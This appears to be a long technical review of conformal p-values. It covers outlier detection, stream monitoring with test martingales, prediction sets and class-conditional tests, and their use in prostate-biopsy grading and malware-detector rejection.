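With ordinary p-values, the unlucky sets overshot the target by 3 to 9 percentage points. The adjustment brought them back to about 20% or below. It barely reduced power where outliers were easy to recognise, but removed most of it where they weren't. On the other two collections, even ordinary p-values detected at most 1.2% of the outliers.

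They tested new cases in batches of ten, using ordinary p-values, Fisher's function and a stricter target of 10%, and identified 60% of the contaminated mammography batches and 97% of the contaminated digit batches.

### How many reference cases the procedure needs

To flag a single outlier among 1,000 new cases at a target of 0.1, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure requires a p-value of at most 0.1/1,000 = 0.0001. With $n$ reference cases, the lowest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so the laboratory needs at least 9,999 reference cases, and the outlier has to score higher than all of them. With the adjusted p-values and $\delta = 0.1$, the laboratory needs about 46,000 reference cases.

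If $k$ outliers all score higher than every reference case, the requirement is only

$$n \ge \frac{m}{k\alpha} - 1,$$

which is 999 reference cases for ten outliers and 99 for a hundred. Rare outliers are therefore expensive to detect even when they are obvious. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that methods based on an explicit model of the data may have more power when outliers are few but strong.

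If the laboratory splits the 1,000 cases into ten batches of 100, each batch needs only 999 reference cases, but the target then applies to each batch separately. If one batch contains the outlier, each of the other nine can still have up to a 10% chance of a false alarm, so the laboratory can expect nearly one batch with a false alarm for every outlier it finds.

### Verdicts that change with the random split

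The verdicts of the split procedure depend on the random split, so a user may want to combine the results of several splits. Averaging the p-values doesn't work, because the average is generally not a valid p-value. Bashari, Epstein and colleagues use e-values instead. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis, so a high value is evidence against that hypothesis. An average of e-values is still an e-value, even when they depend on one another.

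For each split, they find a cutoff $t$ in the manner of Benjamini and Hochberg and give each new case the value

$$e = \frac{n+1}{1 + \#\{\text{reference scores} \ge t\}}$$

if its score is at least $t$, and 0 otherwise. They then average these values over the splits and flag the $k$ cases with the highest averages, for the largest $k$ at which all of them are at least $m/(k\alpha)$. (Their values meet a slightly weaker condition than true e-values, but the false discovery rate still stays within the target.)

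For example, if 4 of 999 reference cases reach the cutoff in every split, a new case above the cutoff gets $1{,}000/5 = 200$ in that split. With 1,000 new cases and a target of 0.1, an average of 200 is enough if at least 50 cases average 200 or more. A case above the cutoff in only three of ten splits averages 60, which is enough only if at least 167 cases average 60 or more. Cases that depend on a lucky split therefore tend not to be flagged.

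In simulations with 1,000 new cases, 100 of them outliers, averaging over ten splits made the verdicts more consistent across repeated analyses. It also found more outliers than a single split when they were easy to detect, but fewer when they were hard. Bashari, Epstein and colleagues caution that the method may lose power where users expect few discoveries.

### Using time, place or group

Foreign cases often come in clusters. Network attacks, for example, may occur mostly at certain hours, so a moderately strange connection is more suspicious at those hours than at others. *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2026) divides each p-value by a weight that is higher where foreign cases seem more common. If the share of foreign cases at some time or place is $\pi$, the ideal weight is $\pi/(1-\pi)$. A p-value of 0.009 then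 becomes 0.001 where 90% of cases are foreign, but 0.89 where 1% are.

The weighted values are no longer valid p-values, so the method estimates the number of false alarms by pairing every new case with a known typical case kept aside for this purpose. Both cases in a pair get the same weight. The method flags a new case only if its weighted value is below both a cutoff and its partner's value. A typical new case and its partner are equally likely to have the lower value, so the number of partners with values below both the cutoff and their new case's value estimates the number of false alarms. The user can learn the weights from the new cases, as long as swapping any new case with its partner would leave the weights unchanged.

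In one simulation, Sun and colleagues tested 3,000 cases in sequence. Foreign cases made up 60% or 90% of four stretches of about 100 cases each, and 1% of the rest. All methods kept the false discovery rate within the 5% target. The weights noticeably raised the power of two scores that they tested with and without weighting. They also looked for 1,000 attacks in network traffic, using the hour of the day as the group. The weights helped more when the attacks were mixed with 24,000 to 26,000 harmless connections than with 8,000 to 10,000.

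The method needs one partner for each new case, so the simulation used 3,000 of its 5,000 typical cases as partners. It also can't flag just a few cases, because its estimate of the number of false alarms is always at least 1. At a target of 5%, it flags either no cases or at least 20. An attacker who knows the pattern could also strike at a quiet hour, when the weights make an alarm less likely.

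### Monitoring a stream

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs the whole batch before it can flag any case. Versions exist for cases that arrive one at a time, but Hennhöfer and colleagues note that these are more conservative because they cannot use later p-values. People monitoring a stream often want to know instead whether its source has changed.

A conformal test martingale answers it by betting. Each new case gets a p-value by comparison with all earlier cases, and then joins them. As *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains, if the whole sequence is exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. (This requires the random tie-breaking described earlier.) An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets before each case that its p-value will not behave like a uniform number. A bet is a non-negative function $f_i$ that averages 1 over the interval from 0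 to 1, and the wealth after $n$ cases is

$$M_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i(p_i).$$

While the source stays the same, the bets are fair and the expected wealth remains 1. If the gambler plans to stop at 100, the probability of getting there can't exceed 1/100, since the expected wealth would otherwise be above 1. This is Ville's inequality. An alarm at a wealth of 100 has a false-alarm probability of at most 1% over a run of any length. By contrast, a laboratory that tests each image at a threshold of 0.01 can expect one false alarm per 100 typical images.

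One simple bet is $f(p) = \varepsilon p^{\varepsilon - 1}$, for a fixed $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged and a p-value of 1 halves it. Three p-values of 0.01 at the start would raise the wealth to 125 and cause an alarm. But each ordinary case typically shrinks the wealth by about 18%, so after 100 of them only a few billionths remain. The gambler would then need about 15 p-values of 0.01 in a row to reach 100. One remedy is to divide the initial wealth among many gamblers who start at different times, so that some still have their full stake when the change comes.

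A second difficulty is that cases from after the change join the comparison set and soon make later ones look ordinary. A fixed reference set prevents this, but the p-values are then no longer independent and uniform. With a particular reference set, typical cases might have an average p-value of 0.51 instead of 0.5, and over enough cases a betting strategy could accumulate large winnings from that difference alone.

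*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) uses a fixed reference set and applies a penalty from earlier work to every bet, to cover the error in that set. With 999 reference cases and 95% confidence in the set, a simple version of the penalty cancels out any shift of up to about 0.04 in the average p-value. Chance differences of that size then can't produce winnings, but real shifts of that size also go undetected, no matter how long the stream runs.

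They combine the tax with gamblers who start at every possible time. When a change came after 4,000 to 8,000 ordinary cases, their method detected it two to five times faster than earlier martingales did, in tests on simulated data and artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs. Its delay grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change. Liu and colleagues prove that no method with a lasting limit on false alarms can do fundamentally better. Many older change detectors guarantee only a minimum average time until a false alarm, so a false alarm is still certain eventually.

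*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a monitor that uses a fixed reference set without such a penalty. It runs 50 martingales with different starting times and multiplies each one's alarm threshold by 50 to account for the others. It relies on measured false-alarm rates, which were low for all the classifiers tested.

If each case joins the comparison set instead, the user can find the exact false-alarm probability by simulation. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) points out that, when there is no change, the martingale has the same probability distribution whatever distribution the data come from, so it can be simulated with random numbers. Ville's inequality allows for an endless run, so a user who will monitor only 1,000 images may be able to set the alarm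 threshold below 100 and still keep the false-alarm probability at 1%.

Even the best bets would miss the shift from (0, 0) to (20, 10) described earlier. An alarm also doesn't identify the foreign cases or the cause, so Hennhöfer and colleagues leave the user to decide how to respond, for example by retraining the model or collecting new reference cases.

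## Testing a case together with its predicted label

The tests so far compare an input with other inputs without using the label the model gives it, so they can miss a typical input with the wrong label. Suppose *E. coli* cells are usually long, *A. baumannii* cells are usually short, and a laboratory's network labels a long cell *A. baumannii*. The image is typical, because the laboratory sees long cells every day. But the cell is unusually long for *A. baumannii*, and a test of the image and label together can detect this. Such a test needs reference cases with correct labels.

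### A p-value for each label

The nonconformity score now depends on both an input and a label, and it is higher the worse the label fits the input. One example is the distance from an image to the nearest training image of that species. The procedure has four steps:

1. Score every reference case with its correct label.
2. Attach one possible label to the new input and score the pair.
3. Compute the p-value of the pair from the reference scores in the usual way.
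4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other label.

Credibility is the largest of these p-values, and confidence is one minus the second largest. The prediction set contains every label whose p-value is above the threshold $\alpha$. The set omits the correct label only when that label's p-value is at or below $\alpha$, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$ if the new case is exchangeable with the reference cases.

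The table gives invented p-values for four images, with 99 reference images and a threshold of 0.05.

| Image | *A. baumannii* | *E. coli* | *K. pneumoniae* | Credibility | Confidence | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label fits | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.98 | *E. coli* |
| Several fit | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.59 | *E. coli*, *K. pneumoniae* |
| None fits | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.99 | Empty |
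| A poor fit wins | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.99 | *E. coli* |

The second image looks familiar, but the laboratory can't tell which of two species it shows. The first and last images have the same prediction set, although *E. coli* fits the last one badly and is predicted only because the other labels fit even worse. Confidence doesn't reveal the poor fit, because it measures how clearly the data rule out the second-best label. It is therefore highest for the two images that fit no label well.

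The label the model predicts may not be the one with the largest p-value. The long cell from the start of this section might be labelled *A. baumannii* with a p-value of 0.02, but have a p-value of 0.60 as *E. coli*. Its credibility is then 0.60, which does not indicate a problem. In *Transcending TRANSCEND*, Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) instead use the p-value of the predicted label, here 0.02. They also call this number credibility, and consider the two definitions equivalent in practice if the score is reasonable.

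Credibility and the predicted label's p-value have different guarantees. A typical case has a credibility of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time, since credibility is never below the p-value of the correct label. The predicted label's p-value can also be low because the prediction is wrong. If the network mislabels 10% of typical images, a threshold of 0.05 could reject up to 15% of them. That is acceptable if the user wants to catch errors, but the rejection rate is not a false-alarm rate in the earlier sense.

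### What an empty prediction set means

A prediction set is empty when the credibility is at or below the threshold. If the correct label is one of those tried, an empty set is wrong because it leaves that label out. An empty set can therefore be a sign that the case belongs to none of the known classes. Jordaney (2019), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Evolving Threats*, trained a classifier on seven families of Windows malware and then gave it files from an eighth, Tracur. The p-values were close to zero for all seven families, but some of the classifier's probabilities were above 0.5.

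But typical cases get empty sets too, at a rate of up to $\alpha$, and whether a set is empty depends on the threshold. The last image in the table has one label in its set at a threshold of 0.05 and none at 0.1. Boman (2026) points out in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* that empty sets are frequent only if the user allows more errors than necessary. In Boman's example, a classifier's first choice is correct for 76% of ImageNet photographs. If the user allows an error rate of 40% and the score is one minus the label's probability, the sets must leave out a correct first choice for at least 16% of photographs. Those sets are empty because every other label has a lower probability. At an allowed error rate of 1%, at most about 1% of sets can be empty.

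A case from outside the training distribution can also get a non-empty prediction set, because it needs to fit only one label. If each label has a 90% chance of being ruled out for such a case, independently of the others, the set is empty 73% of the time with three labels and 12% of the time with 20.

The choice of score matters even more. Boman describes a score that divides the distance to the nearest case with the same label by the distance to the nearest case with a different label. An image at distances of 2 and 6 scores 0.33, and so does one at distances of 200 and 600. Both get the same p-value, even though the second image may look like nothing in the data. A score based on softmax probabilities has a similar weakness.

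Barbero and colleagues say their method succeeds because it treats low credibility as a high probability that the case no longer comes from the training distribution. That interpretation isn't justified because credibility, like any p-value, doesn't account for how common cases from outside that distribution are.

### P-values within each class

So far, each label's p-value has used all the reference cases. The errors can then fall almost entirely on a rare class, just as they could fall on one kind of case in the pooled test of single cells and clumps. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reference images show *A. baumannii* and score higher than all the others, even with their correct label. At a threshold of 0.05, the test then rejects the correct label for a new *A. baumannii* image 50 times in 51.

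Class-conditional p-values avoid this by comparing the new input, under each label, only with reference cases of that class. The calculation is the same as for subgroups of inputs, except that the laboratory doesn't know the new case's class, so it tries every class. The error rate is then at most $\alpha$ within each class. This bound still holds if some species become more common, provided the images of each species look the same as before.

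The drawback is a higher minimum p-value for rare classes. With ten reference images of *A. baumannii*, the p-value for that label can't fall below 1/11, or about 0.09. At a threshold of 0.05, every prediction set therefore includes *A. baumannii*, even the set for a blank frame. No image can have a credibility below 0.09, so a single rare class prevents the test from flagging any image as atypical. Testing only the predicted label limits this problem to images that the network labels *A. baumannii*.

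### Prostate biopsies

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, applied class-conditional p-values to a system that detects cancer in images of prostate biopsies. They trained it on 6,951 biopsies and used 837 others, from 123 men, as reference cases. The nonconformity score came from the system's predicted probability for each label. The labels were "benign" and "cancer", and a biopsy went to a pathologist if its prediction set contained both.

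| Biopsies | Errors, system alone | Errors, conformal | Sent to a pathologist | Empty sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 794 from the same laboratory and scanners | 14 (2%) | 1 (0.1%) | 175 (22%) | 0 |
| 179 with rare kinds of tissue | 44 (25%) | 3 (2%) | 143 (80%) | 0 |

The method caught most errors on the rare tissue, but it gave an automatic answer for only a fifth of that tissue. None of the benign tissue types that mimic cancer got "benign" as its only label.

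According to Olsson and colleagues, an empty set typically means that a case is very different from the training data, yet none of the 179 unusual biopsies got one. This is unsurprising because the system's two probabilities add up to 100%. Suppose the highest cancer probability among the benign reference biopsies is 60%, and the lowest among the cancerous ones is 30%. Under their strict threshold, the system rules out "benign" only above 60% and "cancer" only below 30%. No biopsy can meet both conditions, and any biopsy between 30% and 60% gets both labels. The method amounts to two cutoffs on the system's cancer probability, so strange tissue with a 99% probability of cancer would be labelled cancer and not flagged as unusual.

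The stated confidence level of 99.9% is also slightly too high. There were 471 benign and 366 cancerous reference biopsies, so the usual formula can't give a p-value below 1/472 for the benign label or 1/367 for the cancerous one, and at a threshold of 0.001 it would never rule out either label. The study describes the p-value as the share of reference cases with more extreme scores, which can be zero. The test can then rule out the correct label for a typical cancerous biopsy up to once in 367 times, which corresponds to a confidence level of 99.7%. Even that figure assumes that biopsies from the same man are no more alike than biopsies from different men.

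Grading the cancers on a five-step scale was harder, partly because some grades were rare. The reference set had 176 biopsies of grade 1 but only 24 of grade 5. With reference sets of those sizes and a confidence level of 67%, the true error rate can vary by chance from about 26% to 40% for grade 1, and from 16% to 51% for grade 5. Overall, 49% of the cancers got a single, correct grade. The system on its own graded 67% correctly, but did not indicate which grades were uncertain.

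The p-values also revealed equipment changes. When Olsson and colleagues trained the system on images from one scanner and tested it on images from another, the error rate exceeded its limit at every threshold. A test of whether the predictions had the same distribution as in the reference set needed 49 biopsies to detect the new scanner, and 10 to 12 when the laboratory also differed.

### Nearest neighbours in every layer

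Papernot and McDaniel's *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018), an earlier attempt to measure credibility for neural networks, compares the new input's features with those of the training cases in every layer to check that the training data support the final label. The aim was to give adversarial images low credibility. *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019) explains that the score counts the neighbours whose label differs from the majority's, and that credibility comes from comparing this score with the scores of held-out cases. For example, suppose that 27 of the 30 nearest neighbours, ten from each of three layers, are *E. coli*. The score for that label is 3, and if 40 of 99 held-out images score 3 or more, its p-value is 0.41.

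The count ignores how far away the neighbours are. An image far from all the training data still has nearest neighbours, and if they are all *E. coli*, the image scores 0 and has a credibility of 1. *p-DkNN* (Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues, 2022) therefore also rejects inputs that lie too far outside the region their predicted class occupies.

Dziedzic and colleagues, including Papernot, call the original method's uncertainty estimates "not statistically well-founded". The split procedure's false-alarm guarantee does cover the original credibility, but it doesn't ensure any power to detect unfamiliar inputs. Their replacement tests whether the input is closer to one class than to the others, so a low p-value now supports a label instead of counting against it. The method abstains if no label has a low p-value. It combines layers by doubling their average p-value, which is valid however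 the layers depend on one another.

### Rejecting predictions about malware

Malware detectors go out of date because criminals keep changing their software to evade them. *Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) proposed using p-values to find predictions an ageing detector is likely to get wrong. The method rejects a prediction if the predicted label's p-value is below a threshold for that class. Users choose the thresholds on labelled data, for example to maximise performance on the predictions they keep while rejecting no more than a set share.

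Jordaney's thesis reports the main experiment in detail. The detector, a linear support-vector machine called Drebin, learned from about 129,000 Android apps collected between 2010 and 2012. The test used 9,000 apps, half of them malicious, from a separate collection that runs to 2014. The nonconformity score measured how close an app was to the boundary between the two classes.

| | All apps | Kept | Rejected |
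|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, detected | 1,610 | 1,610 | 0 |
| Malicious, missed | 2,890 | 504 | 2,386 |
| Benign, passed | 4,498 | 4,257 | 241 |
| Benign, wrongly flagged | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Transcend rejected 29% of the apps. Recall, the share of malicious apps that the detector catches, was 36% for all the apps and 76% for those Transcend kept. The detector caught the same 1,610 malicious apps in both cases, and recall rose only because 2,386 missed apps no longer counted. The benefit depends on someone examining the rejected apps, 91% of which were malicious. When Jordaney added the rejected apps to the training data with their correct labels, the detector caught 94% of the malicious apps in another batch.

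Barbero and colleagues objected that joining two separate collections made the change larger and easier to detect than natural drift. One measure of the difference between distributions was 697 for the joined collections, against an average of 190 in Barbero and colleagues' own data. The original Transcend also used a full procedure, which refits the detector for every training case and would have taken an estimated 1.9 years of processor time on their data. Their successor, Transcendent, offers a split version, which took 11.5 hours, and a cross-conformal version, which took about 36.

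They tested it on 259,235 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about a tenth of them malicious. They trained the detector and set the thresholds on the first year, aiming to reject less than 15%, and then left both unchanged for 48 months. The table summarises the F1 scores over those months. F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. The last column uses the detector's probabilities in place of p-values.

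| Version | All apps | Kept | Rejected | Kept, using probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, approximated with ten parts | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Split | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Cross-conformal | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.53 |

Adding a confidence threshold raised the split version's score on kept apps to 0.89 but barely changed the other versions' scores. The rejection rate started near its target and climbed each year, averaging 26 apps a day instead of the planned 20 or so.

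The F1 scores of zero show only that no rejected app was malware the detector had caught, since F1 does not count benign apps that the detector correctly passed. Barbero and colleagues conclude from the zeros that the detector would have misclassified every rejected app, but in Jordaney's experiment, 241 of the rejected apps were benign apps it had correctly passed.

The large advantage of p-values over probabilities is also hard to explain. As Jordaney notes, the usual way of turning a support-vector machine's scores into probabilities preserves their order. In the split version, the p-values should then rank the apps within each predicted class as the probabilities do, apart from ties, so suitable thresholds on either would reject the same apps. The advantage may therefore come from how well the search found thresholds rather than from the p-values themselves.

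### Newer results and objections

Rejection helped much less in a more recent comparison. In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) tested 16 scores, four of them from Transcendent, on Android apps from July 2022 to December 2024. Each month they retrained the detectors with 400 newly labelled apps. They set the rejection thresholds without labels, aiming for 400 rejections a month, or about 12% of incoming apps.

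The four Transcendent versions raised F1 on the kept apps by 6 to 7 percentage points, more than any other score, but the best of them reached an F1 of only 45%. Nine of the 16 scores lowered F1. The results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the apps, the retraining and the way of choosing thresholds differed.

The gain in F1 is also a poor measure of how well a score finds errors. The HCC detector made the same predictions with two different scores. Softmax confidence placed 27% of its errors among the 400 most uncertain apps of the month, but rejection lowered F1 from 39% to 26%. A score based on how poorly an app matched its nearest training neighbours placed only 17% of the errors there, but raised F1 to 43%. Herzog and colleagues explain that F1 falls when a method rejects malware that the detector has caught, but not when it rejects benign apps that the detector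 has correctly passed. A score that rejects only apps labelled benign, as Transcend did in Jordaney's experiment, can't discard a correct detection of malware.

No score ranked more than 31% of a month's errors among that month's 400 most uncertain apps. The Transcendent versions ranked 25% to 27% of the errors there, and random selection would have included 12%. The p-values also didn't slow the detectors' decline over time. The probability that an error was scored as more uncertain than a correct prediction fell from 0.72 in the first six months to 0.65 in the last six for a neural-network detector, and from 0.71 to about 0.60 for the two Transcendent versions built on it.

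The most serious objection is that some errors look typical. CADE measures how far an app is from the centre of each class, and is based on the assumption that errors lie far out. Among the 1% of apps it scored as most typical, 17% of the predictions were wrong, about twice the error rate for all apps. Jordaney had warned of the same problem with p-values. Malware is often designed to be indistinguishable from benign apps, so the wrong label gets a high p-value and passes a threshold that rejects low ones.

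## Deciding whether to rely on the model's output

A model can be wrong about a typical input. This is a common problem, and malware that passes for a benign app is an extreme case of it. A p-value alone is therefore not enough to decide whether to act on the model's answer.

### From a typical case to a correct answer

The usual reasoning has four steps:

1. The case's p-value is above the threshold.
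2. Therefore, the case probably came from the training distribution.
3. The model is accurate on cases from that distribution that resemble this one.
4. Therefore, the model's answer is probably correct.

The second step depends on the test's power and on how common foreign cases are. People tend to leave out the third step, a premise that a test of inputs can't establish because it never uses the correct answers. The network trained on *B. subtilis* and *S. aureus* got nearly a quarter of the images of those species wrong, however typical they were.

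The words "that resemble this one" matter too. Suppose a network correctly labels 98% of single cells and 88% of clumps, and a fifth of the images show clumps. Its overall accuracy is 96%, but the network has a 12% chance of mislabeling a typical clump.

All four combinations of input and answer can occur:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Typical input | An ordinary *E. coli* cell, labelled *E. coli* | A rather short *E. coli* cell, labelled *A. baumannii* |
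| Atypical input | An *E. coli* cell under a brighter lamp, labelled *E. coli* | An *S. aureus* cell, labelled *E. coli* |

A typicality test checks whether a case resembles the training set, but the user wants to know whether the model's output is correct. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, call the set of inputs that a model gets right its scope, and argue that a monitor should detect inputs outside the scope. They illustrate the difference by brightening CIFAR-10 photographs. Their network classified 93.7% of the originals correctly, and 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at three increasing levels of brightness. A monitor that rejected every brightened image and accepted every original would discard mostly right answers at the mildest level and let through the 6.3% of originals that the network got wrong.

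### How well unfamiliarity predicts errors

Guérin and colleagues measured how many errors a perfect detector of foreign images would catch. They simulated the detector by using the known source of each image, and tested it with two network designs and 27 sets of altered or foreign images. In the 18 experiments with new classes, it caught a median of less than 93% of errors, missing those on familiar images. It missed more errors when the images were blurred, brightened or altered by an attacker, and it rejected many correct answers.

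These figures depend on the mix of images. If a network gets 5% of 10,000 familiar images wrong and also receives 10,000 foreign ones, a perfect typicality test catches 10,000 of the 10,500 errors, or 95%. With only 100 foreign images, it catches 100 of 600, or 17%. Even a perfect test would therefore miss most errors in a laboratory that rarely sees foreign species.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) directly compares how well real scores find errors. The scores come from four research fields that had rarely tested their methods against each other's. The main measure is the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all possible thresholds. The table gives it for vision transformers trained on CIFAR-100. In the last three rows, every accepted foreign image counts as an error, and Jaeger and colleagues left out the familiar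 images that the network misclassified.

| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Corrupted, for example by noise | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| Unseen kinds of object within known broad classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

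Across their data sets, softmax confidence was best or close to best except when the images showed new classes. No other method beat it over the whole range of failures. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's comparison also favoured simple probability scores for finding mistakes, and they cite a medical-imaging benchmark with the same result. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites further studies in which techniques tuned to detect foreign inputs did worse at finding errors.

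Softmax confidence is a reasonable guide to whether the predicted label is right, provided that one of the known labels applies, but it doesn't reliably show whether the input is unlike the training data.

Confidence and feature distance can fail together. Li and colleagues, who argue that standard detection methods address the wrong question, trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The network had no correct label for dogs, yet the Mahalanobis distance separated them from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing. The training task hadn't required the network to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats. To find the best that any feature-based score could do, they also trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and foreign images. Even this classifier couldn't fully separate the harder collections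 of foreign images from the familiar ones.

Rounding can make a network's confidence less useful as a score. The top probability is often so close to 1 that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. For a transformer trained on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues found that this rounding affected 82% of images and lowered the AUROC for finding errors from 0.95 to 0.86. In a conformal test, all the rounded images would get the same score. Computing the probabilities in 64-bit arithmetic nearly removes the problem.

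Since the two kinds of score fail on different cases, a user can require an input to pass both. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, accept an answer only if one score indicates a familiar input and another indicates a correct label. The second score helped clearly when foreign images were very different from the training images, but only marginally when they were similar. They measure success with the pair of thresholds that works best on the test images. By this measure, two scores can never do worse than one, because a low enough threshold switches the other score off. A user who has to set both thresholds in advance should expect a smaller gain.

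### What an atypical input takes away

A defender of typicality tests can accept all these findings and still argue that an atypical result is a reason to check the model's answer, even if most such answers turn out to be correct. A measured accuracy of 96% describes images from a particular source, so it doesn't apply to a new image from elsewhere, and the user may have no other figure to go by. The answer may still be right, as with the *E. coli* cell under the brighter lamp, but the user no longer has the evidence for trusting it.

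I think the reply holds for inputs that really are foreign and of an unknown kind.

A flagged case may still be typical. At a threshold of 0.05, up to 5% of typical cases fail the test. The laboratory can measure the model's accuracy on these cases because its labelled held-out images include some. It could also label a few hundred images taken under the new lamp and measure the model's accuracy on those.

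Flagging is also not always what the user needs. Li and colleagues point out that a hospital usually wants a model that works on another hospital's images, not one that only flags them as different. The two aims can conflict. When they trained a network to give uncertain predictions on a set of outliers, it became better at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy on familiar classes in altered images fell by more than 10%.

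For automatic aircraft landing, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether the internal features that the model's estimate depends on are active. If they are not, the system should discard the estimate, even if the image looks valid and the output is confident. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) studies the same task. It adopts Guérin and colleagues' idea of scope and judges monitors by how well they predict the model's errors.

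### Weighing errors against reviews

Whether to check an answer depends on what errors and checks cost. Suppose an error costs 20, a human review costs 1, and the reviewer always finds the right answer. If a share $e$ of the answers is wrong, relying on one costs $20e$ on average, so a review is worthwhile when

$$20e > 1, \quad \text{that is, when } e > 5\%.$$

Suppose the test flags 100 of 1,000 cases and the model is wrong on 30% of them. The table gives the total cost of three policies at two error rates for the other 900 cases.

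| Policy | 4% errors on typical cases | 8% errors on typical cases |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on every answer | 1,320 | 2,040 |
| Review only atypical cases | 820 | 1,540 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The laboratory should review only the atypical cases if the error rate is 4%, but every case if it is 8%, so at the higher rate the typicality test no longer affects the decision. The p-values could be identical in both columns, so the laboratory has to measure the error rates separately.

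The break-even error rate also depends on what share of errors the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches only 60%, a review saves $12e$ instead of $20e$, and the break-even rate rises to 8.3%. Relying on the model's output for typical cases would then be cheaper than reviewing it, even if 8% of those outputs were wrong.

Measuring the error rates takes a fair number of labelled cases. If the model is wrong on 20 of 500 typical cases, the estimated error rate is 4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.5% to 6.1% and includes the break-even point of 5%. Distinguishing 4% from 5% takes about 1,500 cases. Deciding whether to rely on the model for atypical cases takes far fewer, because 15 errors in 50 cases give an interval of about 18% to 45%, well above 5%.

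The error rates also change with the mix of inputs, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a test with a threshold of 0.01 has 60% power against foreign species, and the network is wrong about 4% of the typical images that pass. If 1% of all images are foreign, those that pass raise the error rate among passing images to 4.4%. If 5% are foreign, the rate rises to 6.0%, and reviewing every image becomes cheaper. A laboratory that measured errors only on its held-out *E. coli*, *A. baumannii* and *K. pneumoniae* images would miss this increase.

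Typicality may not be the best way to sort cases for review, either. Suppose the model has high confidence in 80% of the typical cases, with an error rate of 1%, and low confidence in the rest, with an error rate of 16%. The average error rate is still 4%. For every 1,000 typical cases, relying on all the answers gives a loss of 800, while reviewing the 200 low-confidence cases and relying on the other answers gives a loss of 360.

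### Testing correctness directly

If the laboratory has labelled cases, it can use them to directly test the hypothesis that the model's answer is wrong. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, developed a method for this, conformal selection, for problems such as choosing which drug candidates to test. For each candidate, the null hypothesis is that its unknown outcome $Y$ is no higher than a chosen value $c$, and rejecting that hypothesis puts the candidate on the shortlist.

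Ordinary prediction sets are not enough for this purpose. Jin and Candès show this with a collection of molecules, 3% of which are active against HIV. They computed 90% prediction sets and selected every molecule whose set contained only "active". The sets had the promised coverage, but about 80% of the selected molecules were inactive. Coverage is an average over all molecules, and the errors were concentrated among the few selected. Of every 1,000 molecules, about 100 had the set "active" alone, but only about 30 were active, so at least 70 of those sets were wrong. Even with 99% prediction sets, more than 35% of the selected molecules were inactive.

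To apply conformal selection to a model's answers, the user needs reference cases with known correct answers and a score $g$ that predicts how likely each answer is to be right. The p-value for a new answer is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i \le n : \text{answer } i \text{ is wrong and } g_i \ge g_{n+1}\}}{n+1}.$$

A low p-value now suggests that the answer is correct, because few wrong reference answers scored as well. The user then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to all the new answers and accepts those with low enough p-values. If each new case is exchangeable with the reference cases, the expected share of wrong answers among the accepted ones is at most the target.

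For example, suppose 100 of 999 reference answers are wrong, and there are 500 new answers. At some cutoff, 19 wrong reference answers and 210 new answers score high enough. The estimated share of wrong answers among the 210 is

$$\frac{500}{1{,}000} \cdot \frac{1 + 19}{210} = 4.8\%,$$

so the user can accept all 210 at a target of 5%.

These p-values guarantee that, at a threshold of 0.05, the probability that an answer is wrong *and* has a p-value that low is at most 5%. If an answer is wrong, its probability of having a p-value that low can be much higher. In the example, a wrong answer is equally likely to take any of 101 ranks among the wrong answers, and the top 50 ranks give a p-value of 0.05 or less, so about half of wrong answers fall below the threshold. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) instead compares each new answer only with the wrong reference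 answers, which limits the probability that a wrong answer gets a low p-value. The denominator in the example would then be 101, making every p-value about ten times larger.

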